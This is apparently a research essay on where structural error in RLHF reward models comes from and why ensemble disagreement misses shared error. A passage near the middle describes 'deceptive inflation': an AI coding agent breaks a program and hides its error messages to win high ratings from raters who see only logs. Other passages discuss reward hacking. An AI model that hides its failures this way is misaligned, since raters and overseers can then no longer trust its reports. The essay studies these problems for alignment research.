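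The distinction matters for reward models because taking the lowest score from an ensemble is max-min over a short list. The rule guards against trusting the wrong member but not against an error that all the members share. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) uses terms from control engineering for a design of this type, with a "nominal reward function" and an "uncertainty set" of other reward functions. Despite the name, an uncertainty set made up of a finite number of learned rewards corresponds to Q without a belt around it.

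The belt also leaves out some models, because KL(p ‖ q) is infinite when p gives positive probability to an outcome to which q gives zero. If every model in Q gives an answer zero chance of causing harm, that harm doesn't affect the criterion, however small λ is.

### Translating the control engineer's terms

A control engineer writes the real plant as a nominal model plus a weighted perturbation. The corresponding statement for a reward model is

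true reward(x, y) = r_θ(x, y) + w(x, y) · δ(x, y), with |δ| ≤ 1,

where w is the largest error the developer thinks possible for response y to prompt x.

| Control | Reward learning |
|---|---|
| Nominal model G | Fitted reward r_θ |
| Perturbation Δ | Reward gap: the true reward minus the fitted one |
| Weight W, which usually grows with frequency | Bound w, which grows with distance from the training data |
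| Excitation by the command signal | Optimisation pressure on the policy |

The first two rows fit well. The third depends on where the bound comes from. For example, the straight line fitted to short answers predicts a reward of 0.8125L for an answer of L hundred words, when the true reward is L − L²/4. A developer might set w = 0.1875L, which grows with length and covers every error in the training range, from L = 0 to L = 1. Subtracting it leaves a cautious score of 0.625L, which still rises with length, so the policy still writes 400 words. The cautious score there is 2.5 and the true reward is 0. Subtracting the actual gap at each length would lead the policy to write 200 words, the best length, but the developer would need ratings of long answers to know that gap.

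Statisticians measure distance from the training data more exactly with a density ratio. If the policy produces no kind of response more than C times as often as the training data contain it, then the mean squared error over the policy's responses is at most C times the error over the training data. The straight line's mean squared error on the training data is about 0.0008. A policy that writes only answers between 90 and 100 words has C = 10, so its mean squared error is at most about 0.008 and its typical error, the square root of that, is at most about 0.09. A policy that writes 400 words has no finite C, so the bound does not apply. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a density ratio of this kind and calls the growth of the error "misspecification amplification". It assumes that some member of the class is close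 to the truth on every input, because amplification is unavoidable when a good fit is assumed only on the training inputs.

The comparison in the last row, between excitation and optimisation pressure, is the weakest. Both determine which of a model's errors matter. In the Rohrs simulations, a command at 16.1 rad/s made the neglected poles matter, and rewarding a policy for length does the same for the error in the straight line. But an exciting signal also gives the controller new measurements of the real plant. When optimisation leads the policy to new responses, the developer learns nothing about their true reward unless people rate them.

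### What has no counterpart

A control loop is either stable or unstable, and the small-gain test uses a bound on Δ to guarantee stability. Reward learning has no such criterion. The nearest result is that if r_θ is within ε of the true reward for every response, the policy that maximises r_θ loses at most 2ε of true reward, because r_θ may be ε too high for the policy's choice and ε too low for the best response. The loss grows gradually with the error, with no threshold at which everything fails. Instability also eventually shows in a loop's behaviour, whereas training on a wrong reward can converge to a policy that scores very well on that reward. The analogy is closer when developers keep collecting comparisons of the policy's latest responses and refitting the reward model, because this creates a feedback loop.

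Researchers also disagree on how to measure the size of a reward gap. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows why ordinary distance is misleading. A reward multiplied by a million is very far from the original but ranks all policies the same way, while a tiny reward and its negative can be arbitrarily close but rank policies in opposite orders.

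Their remedy is a family of distances called STARC metrics. These first remove differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as a bonus for reaching a situation that is subtracted again on leaving it. They then rescale each reward to a standard size and measure the remaining difference. A STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret, which is the true reward lost by following the other reward. Any other distance that gives both bounds must agree with it up to constant factors, so Skalse and Abate consider these metrics canonical in a certain sense.

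The STARC distance between two rewards depends on the environment's dynamics, meaning how actions change the situation. *STARC* (2023) compares it with two other distances, EPIC and DARD. EPIC doesn't need the dynamics. It bounds regret for optimal policies, but not worst-case regret as the paper defines it. DARD uses the dynamics but was introduced without a regret bound. STARC also treats r and 2r as the same reward, which is a problem in RLHF. With a KL penalty, the two rewards produce different policies, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight β.

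The biggest difference is probably that training pushes a policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. Control engineers plan for the worst Δ, but nothing in an aircraft pushes the real Δ towards it. Suppose many responses are equally good and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The highest-scoring response out of 10 has an expected error of 1.5 standard deviations, which rises to 3.2 out of 1,000. The average error on ordinary responses is therefore a poor guide to the error on responses that an optimised policy will give.

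### The flexible-network objection

Many neural networks are universal approximators, as Jiménez and colleagues stress, so one could object that concern about models outside Q is out of date. If the hypothesis class already contains the true reward, there is no structural error, and every failure comes from too little data or training.

The objection is correct about what large networks *can* represent. But training produces only one of those functions, and which one depends on several things besides the ratings.

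Regularisation is one of them, and the estimation bias it causes can persist in a network of any size. This bias is also hard to detect from the model alone. *Can we trust our models?* (2026), a reply to Jiménez and colleagues, defends using uncertainty estimates in particular regions where they are well calibrated, but it also proves that the spread of a calibrated model's predictions can't reflect its bias.

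Pretraining is another, because developers start a reward model from a language model that has already learned from vast amounts of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love". An earlier study had compared two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data, and found that one ranked "Freedom" highest and the other "Love".

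Christian and colleagues also trained their own pairs of reward models on different base models, with identical data and settings. The difference between the models in each pair was largest at the start, narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through training. With around 100,000 comparisons or more, the gap between Llama and Gemma mostly went away, but the gap between either of them and a third base model, Qwen, did not close at 100,000. Another group's models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that group had used a regulariser designed to preserve the base model's abilities.

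Any of these networks could presumably represent either preference, so the result doesn't show that their model classes are too small. The Llama–Gemma gap also shrank with more data, which can happen with estimation bias but not with structural misspecification. For a developer with 50,000 comparisons, the distinction matters little in practice, and an ensemble whose members share a base model will also share its bias.

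The assumed link between reward and human choice lies outside the network, so enlarging the network can't correct it. Skalse and Abate study this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. They argue that the assumed link will always be somewhat wrong, because a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would have to answer many of the main questions in psychology. They also prove that, for any continuous link, even an arbitrarily small error could in some cases lead the learner to infer nearly the opposite of the true reward.

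The proof relies on rewards close to zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score difference of 0.01 predicts that raters will choose the better answer 50.25% of the time, and a difference of −0.01 predicts 49.75%. A very small error in the model of how people choose can turn one into the other. Skalse and Abate accept that such near-indifference may be unlikely and suggest excluding it, so the theorem gives little reason to fear that strong preferences will be reversed.

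Strong preferences can still come out distorted. Suppose raters pick at random in one comparison out of ten, and the developer's model doesn't allow for this. A perfectly flexible network fitted to one pair at a time would estimate a true reward difference of 5 as 2.8 and a true difference of 10 as 2.9. Collecting more comparisons would only make these wrong estimates more precise.

### When missing coverage is structural

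Gaps in the training data can cause either kind of error. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) considers a model trained on one range of inputs and used on another, with the same underlying relationship in both. If the model class contains the true relationship, fitting the training data eventually gives the best model for the new inputs too. Otherwise, the best fit in one range may not be the best in the other.

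The answer-length example shows both cases. The curve aL + bL² can represent the true reward, and ratings of short answers are enough to determine a and b, so its error at 400 words is parameter error, even though nobody rated an answer that long. The straight line is misspecified, and its pseudo-true slope depends on which answers people rated. If the ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 400 words, the slope would be 0.25 instead of 0.8125.

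| Model | Error at 400 words, with unlimited ratings of answers up to 100 words | Error at 400 words, with unlimited ratings of answers up to 400 words |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.25 | 1 |
| Curve, aL + bL² | 0 | 0 |
| Very flexible network | Could be anything | 0 |

A large reward model is closest to the bottom row. Its hypothesis class contains the true reward function, but ratings of short answers aren't enough to identify it. If structural error means any error that more data of the same kind can't remove, the network's error at 400 words is structural. However, ratings of long answers would correct the network's error, whereas correcting the straight line's error requires a different hypothesis class.

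## Where does structural error in reward models come from?

A developer who fits a reward model to comparisons chooses a hypothesis class and makes four assumptions about the raters: one score per response explains everyone's choices, raters usually choose what they want, they could see what they were judging, and they chose responses for their quality rather than for something that happened to accompany it. If any of these assumptions is false, the reward model can have structural error.

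### Choices that no single score can explain

Bradley–Terry gives each response one number, so a model that scores A above B and B above C must score A above C. A group's majority choices can break this rule even when every member's own choices follow it. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this kind of cycle the Condorcet paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some reward function can reproduce a group's preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. In this example, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters split two to one on each.

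Even when the majority preferences are consistent, the percentages choosing each option may not fit a single score. Under Bradley–Terry, the difference between two options' scores equals the log odds of choosing the first over the second, log(p/(1−p)). So the log odds of A over B plus those of B over C must equal those of A over C. Xing (2026) turns this into an exact test in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*: a single score can represent the choices if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons.

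Suppose A is the best answer and C the worst, and raters choose A over B 52% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 52% of the time. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but under the Bradley–Terry model the first two rates imply that A beats C 72% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fitted model ranks B first, because B wins 59% of its comparisons on average and A wins only 52%.

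Uneven attention could produce figures like these. Raters might spot C's mistake when they see it beside B, which sets out the same calculation, and miss it beside A, which uses a different method. Xing models the log odds of a choice as

η + β · Δ,

where Δ is the difference in reward that the rater would find after careful thought, β is the attention the comparison gets, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the first answer. A nearly even split can mean that two answers are about equally good or that the difference between them is hard to notice. Bradley–Terry treats both as a small difference in reward, so a subtle but serious flaw costs an answer no more than a trivial one.

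The attention β and the difference Δ appear only as a product, so comparisons alone can't separate them. Low attention also makes labels less informative. The number of labels needed to tell which of two answers is better scales as 1/(β²Δ²), so halving the attention quadruples the number of labels needed.

Xing also analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from pairs of language models, and found more inconsistency around loops than sampling noise could produce. Uneven attention or differences in taste between voters could explain this, so the result is evidence against a single score but doesn't show why it fails. Replacing the voters with AI wouldn't necessarily help. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that language models' choices were inconsistent beyond sampling noise in every combination of model and dataset tested.

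Some researchers no longer give each response a single score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a general preference model, which represents each response as a list of numbers and computes the preference between two responses from both their lists. The model can represent cycles, but a cycle has no best response, so the developer needs a different training target, such as a policy that no other policy beats on average.

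### Raters who want different things

Preferences between two options can't form a cycle, but a reward model can still rank the options wrongly. Suppose 60% of raters gain 1 from option A and nothing from B, while the other 40% gain 5 from B and nothing from A.

| Option | Gain for 60% of raters | Gain for 40% of raters | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |

If every rater picks the option they gain more from, A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the fitted model scores it above B. A policy trained on these scores favours A, although B is worth more than three times as much on average. Collecting more data makes this wrong choice more likely. With ten comparisons, B wins a majority about 17% of the time, and the developer picks the better option by luck. With 100 comparisons this happens about 2% of the time, and with 1,000 almost never.

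The example depends on raters never making mistakes. If each rater instead followed Bradley–Terry, with their own gains as the scores, members of the larger group would pick A 73% of the time and members of the smaller group would pick B 99% of the time. B would win 56% of all comparisons, and the fit would rank the options correctly. Raters who care more make fewer mistakes, so their error rates carry some information about how much they care. But the fitted scores would differ by only 0.24, while the average gains differ by 1.4.

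In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. They prove that a model trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks options by their Borda count, which is the share of comparisons an option wins, averaged over the other options. The proof doesn't restrict the scores the model can assign, so a larger network would give the same ranking.

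The Borda count depends on which other options are in the dataset. Suppose the developer adds an option C that the larger group likes least and the smaller group ranks between B and A. Option A now wins 60% of its comparisons against each rival. Option B wins 40% against A but 100% against C, for an average of 70%, so the fit puts B first even though nobody's preference between A and B has changed.

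Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need it.

The fit does rank options by their average benefit when the hidden differences act like random noise with the same distribution for every option. But if raters always pick what they prefer, no method can recover the average in every case, because the comparisons show only which option each person prefers, not by how much. Numerical ratings could supply that information. A least-squares fit to ratings converges to the average, which would be 0.6 for A and 2.0 for B. Using the average assumes that a rating of 5 from one person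 counts as much as ratings of 1 from five others. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They also tested hidden context on a real dataset from Anthropic. Raters had labelled half of the comparisons by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, but the reward model's input didn't include which instruction applied. They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, to check whether each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

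| Labels used in training | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness but scored the harmful answer higher for a quarter of the jailbreaks. In this dataset the developer could train two models, because someone had recorded which instruction each rater followed. If raters interpret a single instruction in different ways, there is usually no record of which interpretation each rater used.

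### Telling goals from biases

A man who buys a lottery ticket every week may want the money and overestimate his chances, or he may know the odds and enjoy the suspense. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They treat a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

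Some of the explanations are absurd. The person may care about nothing and act by fixed habit. They may want to do exactly what they do at each moment, or they may hate everything they do and always fail to avoid it. All three fit every observation. Watching the person for longer wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes complete knowledge of their behaviour.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails when inferring people's goals from their behavior, because absurd explanations are among the simplest and a realistic account of human biases is complicated. Any sensible explanation also has an almost equally simple counterpart, in which the person has the opposite goals and acts against them. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. That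 length depends on the programming language, so they call these claims only semi-formal. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, which it can't get from observation.

Bradley–Terry is an assumption of this kind, since it assumes that raters usually choose what they want. This can't be exactly true, so we need to know how wrong the learned reward becomes when the assumption is slightly wrong.

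### How much error the assumptions tolerate

Researchers have studied structural error mostly in inverse reinforcement learning, where they usually assume that people are Boltzmann-rational. This means that people choose an action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q), where Q is the highest total reward they can expect after taking the action. The temperature parameter β sets how reliably they choose better actions. With two responses to choose from and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

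*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which errors in the assumed model of human behavior are harmless when data are unlimited. If the learned reward must rank every policy as the true reward does, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong β. If the two rewards only need to agree on which policies are best, it is also robust to any person who takes every action at least sometimes but takes the best ones most often. A model that assumes people always act optimally is not robust to any error, even by this weaker standard.

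None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount rate, the factor by which a person values a reward less for each step of delay. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct rate would give a nearly correct reward, but their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), proved that it might not. The paper measures the difference between two rewards with a STARC distance, which is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. However small the error in the discount rate, the learned reward can be about 0.5 from the true one, a typical distance between two unrelated rewards.

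Suppose a traveller can go straight to her destination or stop at a shop on the way. Going straight there is worth 1 to her and the stop is worth nothing. She multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each step of delay, but the learner assumes 0.89. The learner could explain her direct trip by a reward of 1 for going straight there, −890 for entering the shop and +1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a rate of 0.89, the two shop rewards cancel. At her real rate they add to +10, so a policy that maximises this reward for her would always stop at the shop. A slightly wrong model of how actions change the environment can cause the same kind of failure.

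These are worst cases, and a single bad pair of rewards is enough to make a model fail the definition. A learner that preferred small rewards would never explain a simple trip with rewards of −890 and +1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the allowed rewards might avoid some failures, as long as the true reward is still allowed. The theorem also applies only when actions affect what happens next, so it has little bearing on a reward model that scores one finished response. It is more relevant to rewards learned from long tasks.

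Near-indifference can cause reversals even if small rewards are ruled out, because much of a reward may have no effect on choices. If two responses score 10 and 10.01, both scores are large, but a rater would choose between the responses almost at random.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they too begin with a worst case. They prove that in tasks with continuous actions, a human model can be arbitrarily close to the real person and still lead to an enormous error in the inferred reward. But the proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset, and they consider such a mismatch unlikely in practice.

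Their main result rules out such cases by assuming log-concavity. Roughly, this means that as a reward parameter increases, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. If θ* are the true reward parameters and θ̂ the inferred ones, then

average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · average KL(real person ‖ assumed person),

where c is larger when the likelihood has a sharper peak. The bound is linear in the *squared* error, so halving the guaranteed error requires a quarter of the divergence.

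The bound can also be very loose. For a wrong discount rate, Hong and colleagues' formula gives a bound of 7.3 on the divergence when there are four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.9 and 0.89. For comparison, the divergence of a deterministic choice from a uniformly random one among four actions is only 1.4.

Their experiments were more encouraging than the bound. They simulated people who were short-sighted or who overestimated their control over a grid world, and the error in the inferred reward stayed small when the human model was nearly right. They also asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The error fell steadily as the researchers adjusted their model of the player from near-perfect play towards the real players' behaviour.

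The two groups seem to disagree partly because they studied different problems. In the Lunar Lander experiments, the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the pad, so it could not contain large rewards that cancel out. Hong and colleagues also assumed that only one set of parameters fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases. It is false for neural networks, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the scores. The positive theorem therefore gives much stronger support for learning a few meaningful quantities from behaviour than for large reward models.

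Better models of people seem worth having. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality did. One simulated person planned only a few steps ahead and took a nearby reward because a better one was too far away to consider. A learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality inferred that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one. A learner that modeled the short planning horizon would have avoided this mistake.

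### What raters can see and compare

Even with a good model of how people choose, a reward learner can infer the wrong reward if it assumes the wrong set of options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because he doesn't notice a cheaper, larger bag nearby. A robot that assumes he considered both bags will infer that he likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

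They tested such errors in small grid worlds by giving a simulated person one set of possible demonstrations and having the robot assume a different set. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, because the robot's beliefs often didn't shift enough to change its plan. Errors that only made the robot's set too large or too small did no harm on average, as long as both sets contained the best demonstration. The worst losses came when the best demonstration was missing from the person's set but present in the robot's, and each set also contained options the other lacked. In extreme cases, the robot treated the person's choice as the worst available and learned nearly the opposite of the true reward.

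The choice set is less of a problem in ordinary RLHF, because the developer knows which two responses the rater compared. It is more of a problem when the reward model is trained on demonstrations, or on a user's acceptance of a suggestion when the user saw no alternative.

Raters may also see only part of what they are judging. Suppose a rater sees a coding agent's log but can't check the software itself. A working program is worth 1 and a broken one −1. The rater believes that 90% of programs with clean logs work, so she gives a clean log a score of 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−1) = 0.8. An agent that breaks the program and hides the error messages then scores 0.8 instead of −1. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) calls this "deceptive inflation" and shows that RLHF can produce it when the developer wrongly assumes that raters see everything. In the opposite problem, "overjustification", the agent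 sacrifices real performance to make its good work more visible.

Knowing what the rater can see doesn't always solve this. If the developer learns only that clean logs are worth 0.8 on average and that 90% of them come from working programs, the data fit a reward of 1 for success and −1 for hidden failure, but they also fit a reward of 0.8 for both, which gives the agent no reason to fix anything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that some of this ambiguity can remain however much feedback the developer collects. A proof of concept in the paper suggests that modelling the rater's limited view can still improve performance.

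### Features that accompany quality

Good answers are often longer than bad ones, so a reward model can predict many choices from length alone. Whether more data corrects this depends on why length predicts them. If raters like padding, more of their choices will reinforce the bias, and every member of an ensemble trained on those choices will learn it. If raters don't like padding but the better answer is longer in every training pair, the model can't learn from the data which feature mattered. The bias is parameter error only in a third case, where raters don't like padding and the better answer is longer in most pairs but not all. If it is longer in 90% of them, a flexible network should eventually learn from the other 10% to separate length from quality.

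*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) measured such biases in five reward models, most of them near the top of current rankings. On school maths problems, it compared the models' scores for a wrong answer with their scores for a correct answer of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480 words. An older model tended to favour the padded answers. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected. Since different data reversed the bias, it probably comes from the data and not from a limit on what the networks can represent.

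All five models also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated confidently than when they were stated with doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Three of the five models share a training pipeline, so their results are not fully independent.

Fein and colleagues then removed the direction in each network's internal state that separated, for example, padded answers from concise ones. This reduced the biases about length, doubt and the order of answers, with no significant loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. It worked much less well for sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users or agree with them) and for preferences for the writing style of particular language models.

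Part of the sycophancy comes from the raters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an earlier finding that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested public reward models on prompts that contained a misconception, sampling 64 responses that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it for each prompt. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for a substantial share of prompts.

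AI raters can have the same bias even when their instructions discourage it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model chose between responses guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices as a weighted sum of scores on a written rubric, and the weight on sycophancy was positive. Because each weight had a plain meaning, they could see the problem and refit the model so that no undesirable behaviour could have a positive weight.

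The rubric also limits what the reward model can learn. If a bias depends on information that the rubric doesn't record, the model is less able to reproduce it, and the researchers used this to guard against gender discrimination in the labels. The restriction shrinks the hypothesis class, which adds structural error relative to the raters' choices but can bring the reward closer to what people would endorse.

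Correcting a reward model's reliance on one feature may shift that reliance to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several correlated features that each carry some signal about quality, and that a penalty on length is most likely to push a policy towards sycophancy and expressed confidence. A uniform length penalty can also remove useful content. Written rubrics don't remove the pressure towards length. In one set of rubrics the paper cites, criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer responses tended to satisfy more of them.

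## What does disagreement in an ensemble of reward models measure?

Developers often train an ensemble of reward models for the same task, use the average of their scores as the reward, and treat the spread of the scores as a measure of uncertainty. But five models may give an answer nearly the same score because they all learned the same mistake, such as a preference for answers that sound confident, so their agreement may not amount to five independent pieces of evidence.

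### Shared and individual error

Suppose the J members of an ensemble score many possible responses to one prompt. Member j gives a response the score

r_j = q + c + u_j,

where q is the response's true quality, c is the error that all members share on that response, and u_j is member j's own error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this model to work out what averaging removes. Both kinds of error vary from response to response and average zero. The individual errors have equal variance and are independent of each other and of c.

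The error of the average score is c plus the average of the u_j. Averaging divides the variance of the individual errors by J but leaves the shared error as it was, so

Var(error of the mean) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Disagreement, D, is the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. Subtracting the mean from r_j cancels both q and c, which leaves only the difference between u_j and the average individual error. Therefore

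E[D] = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

The shared error c, which control engineers call common-mode error, doesn't appear in this formula. It can be large when disagreement is small, as in the second of these two five-member ensembles.

| Ensemble | Var(c) | Var(u) | Expected disagreement | Variance of the mean's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.04 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Second | 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.01 |

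The second ensemble's members disagree 25 times less, but its average score has more than four times the error variance.

Disagreement can also be high because comparisons fix only the differences between scores. Each member can add its own constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt, which makes the members disagree without changing how any member ranks the responses. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) avoided this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

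### What the shared part contains

If the members share a hypothesis class, their structural error is part of c. With more data they all approach the same pseudo-true parameter, which is why the refitted lines in the answer-length example gave nearly the same wrong prediction.

Some parameter error is also in c, because members that train on the same comparisons are all affected by the same sampling noise. A larger dataset would reduce this error, but you can't detect it by comparing the members.

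Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this with the artificial curve they used to study estimation bias. They drew 20 datasets from the same source, trained networks from 10 random starts on each, and measured the total variation in the predictions. An ordinary ensemble of 10 networks trained on a single dataset fell short of that total, since its spread reflected only the random starts. Training each member on a different random resample of one dataset should capture some of the missing variation, but this also underestimated the total in their experiments.

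Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, found that an ordinary ensemble usually misses the smaller part of the uncertainty, the part due to the data. They simulated new datasets by randomly reweighting the training examples, and trained networks from several random starts on each version. In four classification tasks, the uncertainty due to the data was between 0.21 and 0.55 times the uncertainty due to the random starts, so an ordinary ensemble would capture roughly 65% to 83% of the total. The ratio was 0.42 in the task most like reward modelling, fine-tuning a small language model to classify news articles.

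The two results are compatible, since both papers find that an ordinary ensemble measures variation from training but not from the data. Jain and Bates's theory assumes that the hypothesis class contains the truth, which they admit looks doubtful for deep networks, so their percentages describe only parameter error. They also suggest that a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would. That works for individual errors, but a bigger ensemble does not reduce c.

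Systematic error can also make an ensemble indicate the wrong kind of uncertainty, because the error inflates every member's noise estimate. In the wiggly part of Jiménez and colleagues' curve, the ensemble's noise estimate was high and its members disagreed little, when the reverse would have been correct.

An ensemble can also show no disagreement on a comparison where raters split 60 to 40 because they firmly want different answers, since every member may predict that split. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating an ensemble's spread as a lower bound on the uncertainty that better data or models could remove.

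### Does disagreement predict error?

If disagreement showed where a reward model was wrong, developers could save money by asking raters only about the comparisons on which the ensemble's members disagree. This is a form of active learning, in which the learning algorithm selects its own training examples. It worked in about three quarters of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games in a 2017 experiment.

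Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used ensemble disagreement to choose which comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts to label. They made each ensemble member by copying one pretrained language model, giving it a new random final layer and fine-tuning the whole network on a random half of the comparisons. For each new training example, they drew 16 comparisons at random from a pool of about 93,000 and requested the label of the one that seemed most informative. After 4,096 labels, neither disagreement nor two other selection rules did better than choosing at random.

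To check the uncertainty estimates directly, they then trained one reward model on all the human data and used it as an oracle to label examples for a new ensemble. Since they knew the oracle's exact probabilities, they could measure the ensemble's error on every comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and rose to only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at best about 13% of the variation in error.

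Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs little data because it keeps each member close to that model, which also keeps the members close to each other. The ensemble's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that its average confidence was about equal to its accuracy, but they couldn't be used to tell which predictions were wrong.

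The result comes from a single task, and Gleave and Irving note that random selection may be unusually hard to beat on that task. But the oracle test may have been too easy. The oracle was itself a learned reward model, so any mistake about human preferences that it shared with the ensemble counted as correct.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

A developer might hope to estimate c with some better calculation on the same scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further assumptions, and the proof takes one line of algebra. Let h be any function that assigns a number to each response and averages zero over the responses. Suppose the true quality is q + h instead of q, and the shared error is c − h instead of c. Every member's score is then

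(q + h) + (c − h) + u_j = q + c + u_j,

exactly as before. No statistic calculated from the scores can tell the two cases apart, because the scores are identical.

For example, suppose every member gives answer A a score of 1 and answer B a score of −1. The members may all be right, or the true qualities may be −1 for A and 1 for B, with a shared error of +2 on A and −2 on B. Adding more members wouldn't distinguish these cases, because any change in the assumed true qualities can be offset by an opposite change in every member's error. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about human behaviour has the same form, with biases in place of shared error.

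To separate the two cases, the developer needs either an assumption about the form of c or an outside measurement of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. An anchor could be people's careful ratings or a program that checks the answers to maths problems.

A cheaper option is to use one stronger reward model as the anchor, but its own errors are then counted as the ensemble's. If the anchor's error is independent and has variance τ², subtracting its scores from every member's adds the same error to all of them and raises the estimate of shared variance by τ². In a simulation where the error of the ensemble's average had a true variance of 0.625, an anchor with τ² = 1 produced an estimate of 1.626.

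Two anchors solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. The developer measures the ensemble's error against each anchor and takes the covariance of the two sets of measurements, so the anchors' own errors cancel on average. In the simulation this gave 0.623. Real anchors may not have independent errors. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If both models had measured true quality plus independent noise, the correlation should have been positive.

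### How many independent models is an ensemble worth?

Let ρ be the average correlation between two members' errors and σ² the variance of one member's error. In the model above, ρ is Var(c) divided by Var(c) + Var(u). The variance of the average score's error is then

σ² · (1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J.

If the errors were independent, it would be σ²/J. The ensemble is therefore as good as a smaller number of independent members,

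J_eff = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

This formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling, where it corrects for people in the same neighbourhood giving similar answers. Nine models with ρ = 0.44 are equivalent to 9/4.52, or about two, independent models. As J grows, J_eff approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only about 2.3 independent ones.

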